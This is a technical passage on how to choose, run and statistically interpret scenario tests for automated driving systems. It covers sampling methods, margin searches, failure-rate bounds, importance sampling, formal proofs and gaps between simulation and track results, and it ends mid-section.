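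The original 25 runs contain only a fifth of all triples. A tester can list the missing ones and add runs for those that look dangerous. Covering each value at least once is a much weaker requirement. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) ran about 1,000 pedestrian and cyclist scenarios from a space of 15,120 combinations and used every value of all five parameters. Nine runs could have covered them all, because no parameter had more than nine values.

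The method also does not specify which numbers to use when the "values" are intervals. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a procedure that covers combinations of intervals, draws random numbers inside them, groups the results into clusters and tests the centre of each cluster. The centres are convenient representatives, but averaging tends to remove extreme values, where the margin may be smallest.

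### Random and space-filling samples

Neurohr and colleagues sample a logical scenario at random by fixing a probability distribution over its parameters and drawing values from it. If a failure region fills 1 per cent of the space and every point is equally likely, 299 runs have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once, regardless of the number of parameters. Random runs also avoid the regular patterns that can hide a failure. Drawing 28 runs at random from the full grid would give a 77 per cent chance of including at least one close cut-in with hard braking in slow traffic.

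However, random points form clusters and leave holes. Latin hypercube sampling, a common space-filling method, reduces this problem. For 25 runs, the tester cuts each parameter's range into 25 equal slices, shuffles each parameter's slices separately, and uses every slice once. The gap then takes 25 different values, one in each 3 m slice, compared with five in the combinatorial set. Like any small sample, this one can still miss some combinations of parameters.

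When a tester has several logical scenarios, it matters how the runs are divided among them. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares spreading the runs evenly with allocating them by how often each scenario occurs on the road. Suppose the tester has 1,000 runs for ten scenarios, and the ADS fails in only one of them. An even split gives that scenario 100 runs. Allocation by frequency gives it 20 runs if it makes up 2 per cent of driving and 400 if it makes up 40 per cent. The even split is therefore better at finding failures in rare scenarios but worse at finding them in common ones. The tester usually doesn't know in advance which kind of scenario the ADS will fail in, so it is sensible to give every scenario a minimum number of runs and divide the rest by frequency.

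*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that random testing cannot provide sufficient evidence, even over a very large number of simulated miles, because nobody has explained how those miles correspond to real ones. This objection is sound when the tester reports only a mileage figure, but weaker when the tester samples scenarios from a stated distribution and supports that distribution with traffic data.

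### Searching for the smallest safety margin

A search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. In Hauer and Holzmüller's method, the tester chooses the first scenarios by hand or at random. A program simulates them, scores each one, for example by its safety margin, and proposes new scenarios that it predicts will score worse. The search stops when the scores stop getting worse or when it reaches a limit on rounds or time.

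Genetic algorithms are a common way to propose new scenarios. They keep the runs with the smallest margins, combine the gap from one with the speeds from another, change some values slightly, and repeat. Hauer and Holzmüller note that testers usually can't tell in advance which algorithm will find the worst case fastest. They recommend algorithms that learn as much as possible from each run if simulations are slow, and ones that can run many simulations in parallel if simulations are fast and computers are plentiful.

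The same method can also find excessive caution. Hauer and Holzmüller suggest searching for the largest gap in the next lane that the system still does not move into. Without this check, a system would look safest if it kept so far from other vehicles that it never changed lanes in dense traffic.

*SafePlanner* (2026) compares a guided search with random inputs in tests of the planning part of a driving system. In seven hours, the guided search found ten bugs and random testing found four. Random testing found nothing new after the third hour, while the guided search kept finding bugs throughout. Random testing missed at least six bugs, but a tester using only random inputs might have concluded from the last four hours that few were left.

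This comparison covers one tool and its own baselines, so it doesn't show that search performs better in general. *Drivora* (2026) provides a common platform for such comparisons, with 12 driving systems available through one interface, but leaves a comprehensive evaluation of techniques to future work.

### How a search misleads

A search that only minimises the ADS's margin tends to return unavoidable collisions, like those in the worst corner of the cut-in's parameter space. The tester can check for this by running the reference driver model on the same scenarios. If the model collides in all of them, the collisions were physically unavoidable and don't help evaluate the ADS. The tester can fix this by restricting the search to scenarios in which the reference driver model avoids a collision, and minimising the ADS's margin among those.

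A search can also find the same failure repeatedly. It might report 200 collisions, all with gaps of 22–24 m and speed differences of 44–46 km/h, because it chooses new runs close to those that have already failed. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that search methods focus mainly on producing violations and that ensuring diverse scenarios remains a challenge. The tester should plot the failed runs, group those that lie close together and count the groups. To find other failures, the program can penalise scenarios close to known failures, or developers can fix the fault and repeat the search.

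Runs with different parameter values can look almost the same, so comparing what happened in them also helps. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* develops scores for a set of recorded vehicle paths as a whole and uses these scores to compare methods of producing variety.

A search that finds no collision does not by itself prove that none exists. It may have stopped at a point where every small change increases the margin, although a collision lies further away. Or the margin may not shrink as the search approaches a collision, as with the earlier detector's narrow blind band, which a search is little more likely to hit than random testing is. A tester can check a search by planting a known fault in a copy of the software, running the search from several starting points and counting how often it finds the fault. Finding it shows that the search works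 for faults of that kind, but not that the original software is free of them.

### Sampling near the edge of the failure region

Minimising the margin leads to the worst collisions, but a tester often needs to know where collisions begin. This is simple with one parameter. If the vehicle collides at a gap of 5 m and passes at 80 m, the tester tries the middle and keeps halving the interval in which the result changes. Provided the result changes only once, ten more runs locate the change to within 7 cm, whereas 12 evenly spaced runs would locate it only to within 7 m.

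With six parameters, the edge is a surface, and a cheap statistical model has to take the place of halving. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run a space-filling sample, for example 100 cut-ins.
2. Fit a model that predicts the margin at any point and estimates its own uncertainty. A Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby points have similar margins, is a common choice.
3. Run the scenario whose result is most in doubt, add it to the data, fit the model again and repeat.

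Suppose the model predicts margins of 0.3 m, 4 m and −6 m for three untested cut-ins, with uncertainties of 1.5 m, 2 m and 1 m. The tester runs the first because its predicted margin is only a fifth of its uncertainty away from zero. The third is almost certainly a collision, so running it would add little information about the boundary between safe cut-ins and collisions.

Hauer and Holzmüller cite work that used learned models in a similar way to speed up the search for an emergency braking system's worst scenarios. Such a model smooths over the jump where the ADS switches from one manoeuvre to another, and may predict a pass with low uncertainty where the vehicle collides. New results that often fall outside the model's predicted range are a sign of this problem. The procedure rarely tests points where the model's uncertainty is low, so the tester should reserve some runs, perhaps one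 in five, for points chosen at random.

### Critical configurations in open autopilots

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the University of Grenoble Alpes, and colleagues use the vehicle's ability to brake and accelerate to calculate which situations to test. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, they consider situations in which the ego vehicle must either wait or go, such as merging onto a main road, and look for the tightest one in which going is still safe.

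When the ego vehicle merges, an arriving car on the main road must have room to stop behind it. That car therefore has to be at least

v × T + B(v)

away, where v is the speed limit, T the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the merging point and B(v) the distance needed to stop from speed v. For Apollo approaching at 5 m/s, T is about 1.1 seconds. On an 80 km/h road, the arriving car covers 24.6 m in that time and needs another 59.5 m to stop, so the critical distance is 84.1 m. A similar condition ensures that the ego vehicle can stop behind a stationary vehicle after the merge. Since a safe response exists in each test, a collision counts against the autopilot.

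The team tested Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. They varied the distances to the other two vehicles from 0 to 320 m in steps of 40 m, and added finer steps where the autopilot changed from waiting to going.

| Situation | Tests | Tests with a defect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 781 | 17% |
| Lane change | 5,967 | 1,282 | 21% |
| Crossing with a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 | 50% |
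| Crossing with traffic lights | 230 | 80 | 35% |
| Total | 14,506 | 3,962 | 27% |

Defects include traffic violations, software failures and blocked roads as well as accidents. The team placed more tests where behaviour changed, so the shares are not failure rates for ordinary driving. The figure of 3,962 is not a count of separate faults either. Apollo's software failed in 667 lane-change tests, many at neighbouring distances, so a few faults could account for all 667 failures.

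Apollo's merging results show the benefit of the finer steps. It had eight accidents in 1,002 tests, all when it started from a standstill with the arriving car 90 m away. Apollo waited at 85 m and never collided at 95 m, but at 90 m it set off just as the other car reached the merging point and hit that car's side. The 40 m grid, which has points at 80 and 120 m, would have missed all eight accidents, as would testing only at the calculated critical distance of 59.5 m, where Apollo waited safely. The calculation helped choose the region to test, but passing at the critical distance did not guarantee that Apollo would be safe when the other car was farther away.

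*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, which use neural networks to turn sensor data into a planned path or directly into steering and braking. All four failed at least one test after passing a harder one. Among the four earlier autopilots, only Apollo did. The new autopilots reached top speeds of only 14–23 km/h, so the tests could not reveal faults that appear only at higher speeds.

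The critical tests also failed to reveal that InterFuser and MILE ignore red lights. In the traffic-light tests, the light turns yellow just as the run begins, and the right decision may be to drive on. Both systems drove on and mostly passed, so tests near the critical point could not show whether they had chosen well or ignored the light. When the team tried a steady red light, both drove through it.

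Li and colleagues ran the same autopilots on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark with longer routes and ordinary traffic. It exposed failures to follow other vehicles safely and to stop at red lights, but few accidents at merges and crossings. Its score doesn't distinguish avoidable from unavoidable collisions. In one set of routes, MILE had accidents in 55 of 116 tests with a crossing pedestrian. Some of these may have been unavoidable, because the simulated pedestrian doesn't stop and can walk into the side of the vehicle. Transfuser came second overall although it caused the most accidents in normal traffic. A tester needs both ordinary and critical scenarios, and should judge each collision by whether the vehicle could have avoided it.

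### A minimum scenario set

Arab and colleagues propose combining several of these methods. They divide each parameter's range into bins, so that the parameter space becomes a set of cells, and define a minimum scenario set as the smallest set of tests that meets four conditions:

- Every cell that the tester has chosen to track contains a specified number of tests.
- At least one test lies at each edge of every bin, where this is feasible.
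- The tests include every permitted pair, or every triple, of bins for the influential parameters.
- Each malfunction identified in the hazard analysis, such as braking too late, has a specified number of tests.

Finding the smallest such set is a hard combinatorial problem, so Arab and colleagues build a set step by step. They begin with the bin edges and add a covering array, a list of runs like the 25 above that contains every required combination. They then choose tests for the malfunctions, preferably in cells that are still empty, and add random tests until every tracked cell has enough tests. The resulting set meets the conditions but may not be the smallest.

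The number of tests per cell decides whether the set is small. To estimate the success rate in a cell to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, Arab and colleagues require

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

independent tests. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 185 tests. Tracking all 15,625 cells of a cut-in with five bins per parameter would take 2.9 million runs. Arab and colleagues say that the guarantee holds for every cell at once, but the formula supports it only for one cell at a time. To cover all 15,625 together, the standard correction replaces δ with δ/15,625, which raises the requirement to 668 tests per cell and more than ten million in total. The set stays small only if the tester tracks few cells or accepts rough estimates.

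The proposal is useful because each test has a stated purpose that an assessor can check. It also makes up for some weaknesses of the individual methods, since the malfunction tests can add a dangerous triple that the pairs leave out. But Arab and colleagues did not build such a set in their case study. They ran 1,880 simulations in grids that varied two parameters at a time, so their results don't show how many faults a minimum set would find or miss.

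### Dividing runs between simulation and test track

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that scenario-based tests typically run in simulation. One reason is that track tests are slow. If setting up and driving a cut-in on a track takes 20 minutes, a team can complete 24 runs in an eight-hour day. The 13,750 runs of the full grid would take 573 days, while the 28 runs that cover every pair would take just over one day.

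*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that many sampling and optimisation methods assume a cheap simulator and ignore the cost of each test. Large random samples and genetic algorithms therefore belong in simulation. The track is better used to check the simulator and confirm its most important results. With two days on the track, a team might divide 48 runs of the cut-in as follows.

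| Purpose | Track runs | How to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Check the simulator across the parameter space | 12 | Space-filling sample |
| Check the edge of the failure region | 16 | Simulated margins close to zero, on both sides |
| Measure variation between identical runs | 10 | One demanding scenario, repeated |
| Confirm failures found in simulation | 10 | One or two from each group of similar failures |

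The figures are illustrative. If simulator results have already closely matched track results for this vehicle, the team can do fewer general checks and confirm more failures. The team should do more checks if the vehicle has a new tyre, sensor or braking system, because a simulator may represent these parts badly. For runs that may end in a collision, the team needs a soft dummy car as the target.

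The team should choose the 12 general checks only after it has finished adjusting the simulator, so that nobody can tune the simulator to match them. For each track run, the team then repeats the simulation with the speeds and gap that occurred on the track and compares the two margins. If the margins differ by up to 2 m, a simulated pass with a margin of 1 m could be a collision on the track. The team should then treat every simulated result between −2 and 2 m as undecided, and use further track runs or a better simulator to settle the ones that matter.

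## What can be claimed about scenarios that were not run

After testing, a manufacturer still has to make some claim about the cut-ins that nobody ran. It can estimate how often the ADS would fail in traffic, with an uncertainty that shrinks as the number of runs grows, but the accuracy of the estimate also depends on how the runs were sampled. It can also model the vehicles mathematically and try to prove that no cut-in in some region of the parameter space ends in a collision, though the proof applies to the real vehicles only if the model describes them accurately enough.

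### The rule of three

Suppose an ADS fails in a fraction p of cut-ins, and a tester draws n cut-ins at random and independently. The probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n do pass, the tester looks for the largest p that would still have given this result a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

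p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who has seen 1,000 runs pass with no failures can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. If one run fails, the 3 in that fraction becomes 4.7, and if two fail, it becomes 6.3.

Small test sets support only weak claims. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, a Tesla passed five track tests with a left-turning car and five with a crossing pedestrian. Passing five randomly chosen tests is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent (using the exact formula, because the 3/n approximation is too rough for so few runs).

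The same assessment states 95 per cent confidence in Autoware's cut-in result, but this figure depends on an assumption in Part I that a pass also covers similar cases nearby, with a smaller neighbourhood for harder cases. Like the Lipschitz bound, this is an assumption about smoothness, and the passes do not test it. Autoware passed 36 cases, and if these had been sampled at random, a failure rate of up to 8 per cent could not be ruled out at the same confidence.

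The rule of three holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the runs. Suppose the vehicle passes 1,000 cut-ins drawn uniformly at random from the parameter space. If a failure region fills 0.1 per cent of that space, there is a 37 per cent chance that all 1,000 runs would miss it. If the region contains the short gaps of congested traffic, 5 per cent of real cut-ins might fall inside it. At 4.7 cut-ins an hour, the rate in the Dutch researchers' recordings described earlier, the vehicle would then fail about once every four hours.

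Runs that a search program picked, or that an engineer placed at the edges of the ranges, don't count towards n. Runs of an earlier software version don't count either, unless the manufacturer can show that the change makes no difference. Zhao and colleagues call it an open question whether every update, however minor, requires repeating the tests. Traffic also changes. Neurohr and colleagues expect human drivers to react to automated vehicles, which would make a distribution recorded before those vehicles were introduced out of date.

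### Hours and miles without a death

The European Commission's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour still stands, because the 2026 amendment left that part of the text alone. By the rule of three, demonstrating it takes

3/10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would need just over eight years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to 47 million hours.

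Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, asked the same question about distance. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that automated vehicles match that rate takes 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, and the rule of three gives the same number. American drivers, who cover nearly 3 trillion miles a year according to RAND, drive that far in about 48 minutes. A hundred test vehicles averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years.

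Showing that a vehicle is better than human drivers takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for an improvement of 20 per cent. So many miles are needed because the number of deaths varies by chance. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths and the better vehicle about 43.6. The standard deviation for the better vehicle is the square root of 43.6, or 6.6, so the difference of 10.9 deaths is only 1.65 standard deviations, just enough for 95 per cent confidence. Even then, a vehicle that really is 20 per cent better would pass only about half the time. *Automated Driving System Safety* objects that such models use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. With 44 expected deaths the error is small, but a test that ends after two or three deaths needs an exact calculation.

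A more basic objection is that these calculations ignore everything known about the vehicle except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this unrealistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions. It asks instead how much the driving adds to what the developers could already claim.

Prior evidence can greatly reduce the amount of driving needed. Suppose the design evidence makes it 90 per cent likely that the death rate is at the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour and 10 per cent likely that it is ten times higher. About 830,000 hours without a death then raise the probability that the target is met to 95 per cent. If the higher rate is only twice the target, it takes 7.5 million hours, because the two rates are harder to tell apart. The result therefore depends heavily on the rates and probabilities chosen before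 driving begins, and an assessor should ask for the evidence behind them.

### Weighting scenarios by exposure

Scenario tests give a failure rate per encounter, while the Commission's figure is per hour. To convert one into the other, the tester multiplies each scenario's failure probability p by the number of such encounters per hour f, and adds up the results:

failures per hour = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f_k p_k.

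The first two frequencies in the table below come from the same 63 hours of recordings as the cut-in rate. The other figures are illustrative.

| Logical scenario | Encounters per hour | Failures per encounter | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 4.7 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pedestrian on the motorway | 0.0001 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
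| **Total** | | | **2.1 × 10⁻⁷** |

The pedestrian appears only once in 10,000 hours but accounts for nearly half the total. Each encounter must belong to exactly one scenario. A car that cuts in and then brakes could fit both of the first two rows, and the sum would then count it twice. Encounters that fit no scenario on the list are missing from the sum, although they contribute to the real failure rate.

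When the tester has upper bounds instead of known probabilities, all the bounds must hold at the same time. With ten scenarios, replacing each bound of 3/n with 5.3/n gives 95 per cent confidence that all ten bounds hold.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of dangerous scenarios without weighting them by how often they occur, which requires no traffic data. It argues that comparing highly automated vehicles this way gives approximately the same result as comparing their crash rates. This can't be true of every pair of systems. One system might fail in a region that covers 1 per cent of the parameter space but contains a tenth of real cut-ins, while another fails in a region that covers 2 per cent but contains hardly any. Volume would favour the first system, even though it would fail more often in traffic. A volume also cannot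 be compared with a limit on deaths per hour.

For the cut-in alone, showing fewer than 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour requires 3 × 4.7/10⁻⁷ = 141 million random runs without a collision. At 30 seconds each, these runs would take 49 days on 1,000 simulators working in real time. That is feasible but wasteful, because nearly all of these cut-ins would be harmless.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling runs dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then corrects for this. If P(x) is the probability of encounter x in traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, each failure counts with the weight

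W(x) = P(x)/q(x).

The tester adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the total number of runs.

Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is severe, and the ADS collides in a tenth of the severe ones and in none of the others. The true collision rate is 1 in 100,000. The tester makes half of 1,000 runs severe, and about 50 of them end in a collision. Each has the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

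50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00001,

which is correct. Random sampling from traffic would need about five million runs for the same precision.

The method can still give a misleading estimate if the tester is wrong about which cut-ins are dangerous. The 500 mild runs represent 99.99 per cent of traffic, and by the rule of three, 500 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent. If the ADS has a fault that affects one mild cut-in in 10,000, the true collision rate is eleven times the estimate, and the 500 runs will probably miss the fault. Statisticians call the method unbiased because its estimates are correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test, but a manufacturer usually runs the test only once. The saving is therefore justified only if there are good reasons to believe that mild cut-ins are safe.

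*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, published in October 2026, applies importance sampling to whole journeys. In simulation, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps among other vehicles at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. Part I explains that a program picks the vehicle that poses the greatest danger at each critical moment. For each manoeuvre that vehicle could make, the program multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that it would cause a crash. It then makes the manoeuvres with the highest products more likely. The weight of a lap is the product of the ratios P/q over all its time steps, where P is the probability that a human driver would make the manoeuvre and q is the probability the program gives it. If the program raises the chance of running a red light from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in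 10, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

The estimate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles. The assessment reports a speed-up of "orders of magnitude" from this kind of sampling but gives no more exact figure. The gain mattered less for Autoware than it would for a safer system, because at the estimated rate even ordinary simulated traffic would have produced a crash about every 330 miles. A vehicle as safe as a human driver would average 333,000 miles between crashes.

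The crash probabilities that guide the program come from a model of human driving, which stands in for the unknown ADS. If the ADS has trouble in situations that people handle easily, these probabilities do not lead the program to make those situations more common. The simulated traffic closely reproduces the human crash rate, at 2.93 crashes per million miles, but this is weak evidence of realism because the team had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to match crash statistics.

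### Computing every position a vehicle can reach

Reachability analysis examines a whole set of possible runs together instead of one at a time. The engineer starts with all the positions and speeds the vehicles may have, specifies how hard each can accelerate, brake or steer, and computes everything they could reach at each later moment. If the areas two vehicles can occupy never overlap, no behaviour within these limits leads to a collision between them.

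In one cut-in, the ego vehicle is travelling at 110 km/h and the other car is 25 m ahead at 80 km/h. The other car may brake at any rate up to 6 m/s² from the start. The ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second. Distances are measured from the ego vehicle's starting point.

| Time | Front of the ego vehicle | Rear of the other car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 29.8 m | 44.2–47.2 m |
| 2 s | 54.4 m | 57.4–69.4 m |
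| 3 s | 72.9 m | 64.7–91.7 m |

After three seconds the ego vehicle could be where the other car is, so the analysis cannot rule out a collision. If the other car's braking is limited to 2 m/s², as in the concrete instance, the ego vehicle never catches up, and one calculation covers every pattern of braking up to that limit.

The choice of limits on what other drivers may do is therefore crucial. Zhao and colleagues note that if every other driver may try to hit the ego vehicle, it will probably face a collision every few seconds, which makes the analysis useless. The analysis understates the risk if it assumes that all other drivers obey every rule and hold their speeds.

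The calculation can also work backwards from a collision to find all the states from which the ego vehicle cannot avoid a crash. This identifies the instances that a pass rule should excuse. For detailed vehicle models, the exact sets take too long to compute, so programs often use larger sets that are certain to contain them. This preserves a guarantee of safety but can raise false alarms.

### A proof for vehicle following

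Theorem proving uses a logical argument instead of computed sets. Someone states assumptions and a conclusion, and a program accepts a proof that the conclusion follows from them only if every step obeys formal rules.

Consider the ego vehicle following another car in its lane. Their speeds are v and w, and the gap between them is s. The other car can brake at up to B and never reverses. The ego vehicle can brake at b, which is no greater than B. Define a reserve

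R = s + w²/(2B) − v²/(2b).

This is the distance that would separate the vehicles if both braked to a standstill now, the other car at B and the ego vehicle at b. The ADS checks R every T seconds. If R is greater than vT, it holds its speed until the next check, and otherwise it brakes at b. The proof that the vehicles never touch has five steps:

1. R is positive at the first check. This is an assumption about the start.
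2. The other car cannot reduce R. Its motion adds w to the gap each second. Braking at a rate a takes away wa/B, which is at most w because a is at most B.
3. The ego vehicle does not reduce R while it brakes. Its motion takes v from the gap each second, and braking at b returns exactly v by shortening its stopping distance.
4. Holding speed reduces R by at most vT before the next check. The ADS does this only when R is greater than vT, so R stays positive.
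5. The vehicles cannot touch while R is positive. At first contact the gap is zero and the ego vehicle is at least as fast as the other car. R is then w²/(2B) − v²/(2b), which cannot be positive when v ≥ w and B ≥ b.

The hard part is finding a quantity like R that stays positive throughout, and people often have to supply it. Once they have it, the proof covers every speed, every gap with a sufficient reserve, and every way the other car might brake, including patterns no tester would think of.

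Real brakes take time to respond, and a delay of 0.25 seconds uses up to 0.25v of the reserve. R therefore has to exceed that amount at the start, and the ADS has to add it to the threshold in each check. With B = 7.8 m/s² and b = 6 m/s², the gap needed at 108 km/h is then 25 m, the same as under the Commission's rule for following.

The proof does not apply to the cut-in, because the other car determines the gap. In the concrete instance, R is about −21 m when the lane change begins. The ego vehicle can still avoid a collision if the other car brakes gently, but no controller could guarantee this if the other car braked fully.

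Zhao and colleagues explain that theorem proving has mostly handled fairly simple systems that change in discrete steps. Some extensions cover continuous motion, including a logic that can express and prove that braking earlier lowers the speed of a collision. A proof also requires knowing how the ADS decides, so an outside assessor who can't see the software has to rely on tests.

### Verified volume

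Zhao and colleagues propose measuring both tests and proofs by the share of the parameter space they have shown to be safe. The total volume of that space is the product of the lengths of all the ranges, multiplied by the number of combinations of any discrete parameters. A proof covers a region directly, but a single test has no volume, so they give it a box that extends a distance wᵢ to either side in each parameter, where wᵢ is the resolution the verification requires. The number of tests needed is the total volume divided by the volume of one box.

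For the cut-in, boxes could be 10 km/h wide for both speeds, 5 m for the gap, 0.5 m/s for the sideways speed, 0.25 m for the lane width and 1 m/s² for the braking. Ignoring the constraint on the other car's speed, filling the space takes

7 × 6 × 15 × 3 × 1 × 6 = 11,340 tests.

Doubling the box size in every parameter except lane width would reduce this to 355. The tester could report full coverage either way, because the box size is a convention and the calculation does not show that the ADS behaves the same way throughout a box.

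How much of the parameter space a proof covers depends on its assumptions. In the logical scenario for following, the time gap starts at 0.8 seconds and the ego vehicle's speed goes up to 130 km/h. If the other car's maximum braking, B, is assumed to be 7.8 m/s² and the delay is 0.25 seconds, the proof covers 98.6 per cent of the space. The uncovered part has time gaps below 0.95 seconds and speeds above 103 km/h. But the scenario limits the other car's braking to 7 m/s², and with B = 7 m/s² the proof covers the whole space. The manufacturer can therefore make a claim about the entire logical scenario, although the Commission's rule requires the vehicle to cope with full braking, which can exceed 7 m/s² on a dry road.

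A finished controller may not fully meet its specification. Zhao and colleagues define the penetration rate as the share of the claimed volume in which the specification holds. They expect it to be below 100 per cent in practice, because models simplify and controllers have limits, and they regard calculating it as an open problem. Even a high figure must be weighted by exposure to indicate risk, because the missing 1.4 per cent of the car-following scenario consists of fast driving at short distances, which is common on busy motorways.

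### When the model is wrong

The proof for car following assumes that the ego vehicle can brake at 6 m/s². If worn brakes or a heavy load reduce this to 4 m/s² while the car ahead can still brake at 7.8 m/s², the gap needed at 108 km/h grows from 25 m to 62 m. The proof is still logically valid, but it no longer applies to the vehicle.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) examines an error of this kind. It calculates the starting states from which a following vehicle should be able to avoid a collision if it brakes at 8 m/s², then simulates one that can brake at only 3 m/s². The failures occupy a small region near the edge of the supposedly safe set, where plain random sampling would probably miss them. With n runs, the error of importance sampling fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for plain sampling, so reducing the error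 to a tenth took about ten times as many runs instead of a hundred.

The proof also assumes that the ADS knows the gap and both speeds. An ADS that fails to detect the car ahead will not calculate the right reserve. Autoware's estimated crash rate has the same limitation, because the team bypassed its perception software and gave it the true positions of all other vehicles. The rate therefore covers only Autoware's decisions, and the complete system would probably have a higher rate because of perception errors.

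### How far simulated and real results differ

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared a simulator with a test track in California. An automated vehicle turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed, hesitated and walked on. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far it walked before hesitating and how long it waited. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3 per cent of the safe ones were also safe there. In one of the unsafe track runs, the vehicle hit the dummy.

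The simulator was useful for choosing track tests. It was much less suitable for estimating a failure rate, because about one simulated pass in 15 was wrong. That figure could come from as few as 15 runs, in which case the true share of wrong passes could be as high as 28 per cent.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for the cause of such differences. They drove a small vehicle around obstacles on indoor tracks and repeated the runs in a simulator. In a third setup, called mixed reality, the real vehicle drove on the real track while a program inserted virtual objects into its sensor data. The table shows the number of failed runs.

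| System and track | Real | Simulated | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules using laser scans, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network using a camera, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network using a camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator produced both false failures and false passes, and for the neural network it gave the wrong result in every run on these two tracks. Perception was the main problem. When the team gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation. The simulator also got the vehicle's motion wrong, making its left turning circle 45 per cent too tight. But the neural network still failed all five runs when the team used the real vehicle with simulated sensor data, which removed most of the errors in motion. These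 were slow indoor runs with a model vehicle, so the failure counts are weak evidence about motorways. They are a reason to distrust a simulated failure rate for any system whose sensors the simulator imitates badly.

Few studies trace a difference between simulation and reality from its source to the test result. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of such differences. About three quarters tried to reduce them, but only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensing, the behaviour of the ADS, the motion of the vehicle and safety outcomes. Measuring several of these areas still does not establish which difference changed a pass into a failure. For example, a more realistic camera image may not make the test result more reliable.

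The size of a simulated test campaign cannot make up for this. If p is the simulated failure rate, c the share of simulated failures that would also occur in reality, and m the share of simulated passes that would fail in reality, the real failure rate is

cp + m(1 − p).

When p is tiny, m determines the result. Suppose a team has 141 million simulated passes, repeats 48 of them, chosen at random, on a track and finds no disagreement. By the rule of three, m could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Reducing that bound to one in a million would take three million track runs without a disagreement.

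Comparing safety margins, as in the earlier track programme, gives more information per run than comparing verdicts, but 48 runs give little evidence of how often very large errors occur. The manufacturer therefore has to support its failure rate with separate checks of the tyres, brakes and sensors in the simulator, and with an argument that the ADS will not meet conditions in which they behave differently. EU law includes principles for judging the credibility of simulation tools, so the assessor has to examine the simulator as well as its results.

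## Measuring coverage and judging it for approval

A manufacturer applying for approval may summarise its tests in one coverage figure, such as "98 per cent of the ODD". Coverage is the share of a defined set of scenarios that the tests have exercised, so the figure means little until the manufacturer specifies the set. If the set is all the logical scenarios that the ODD requires, the figure shows how many of those kinds of encounter the tests include. If the set is the parameter space of one logical scenario, the figure shows how thoroughly the test runs cover that space.

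A test programme can thoroughly cover each scenario on its list even though the list is incomplete. Suppose the list for a motorway system contains cut-ins, following and lane changes, but no wrong-way drivers. The test runs can fill the parameter spaces of all three scenarios without including an oncoming vehicle.

### Whether the list of scenarios is complete

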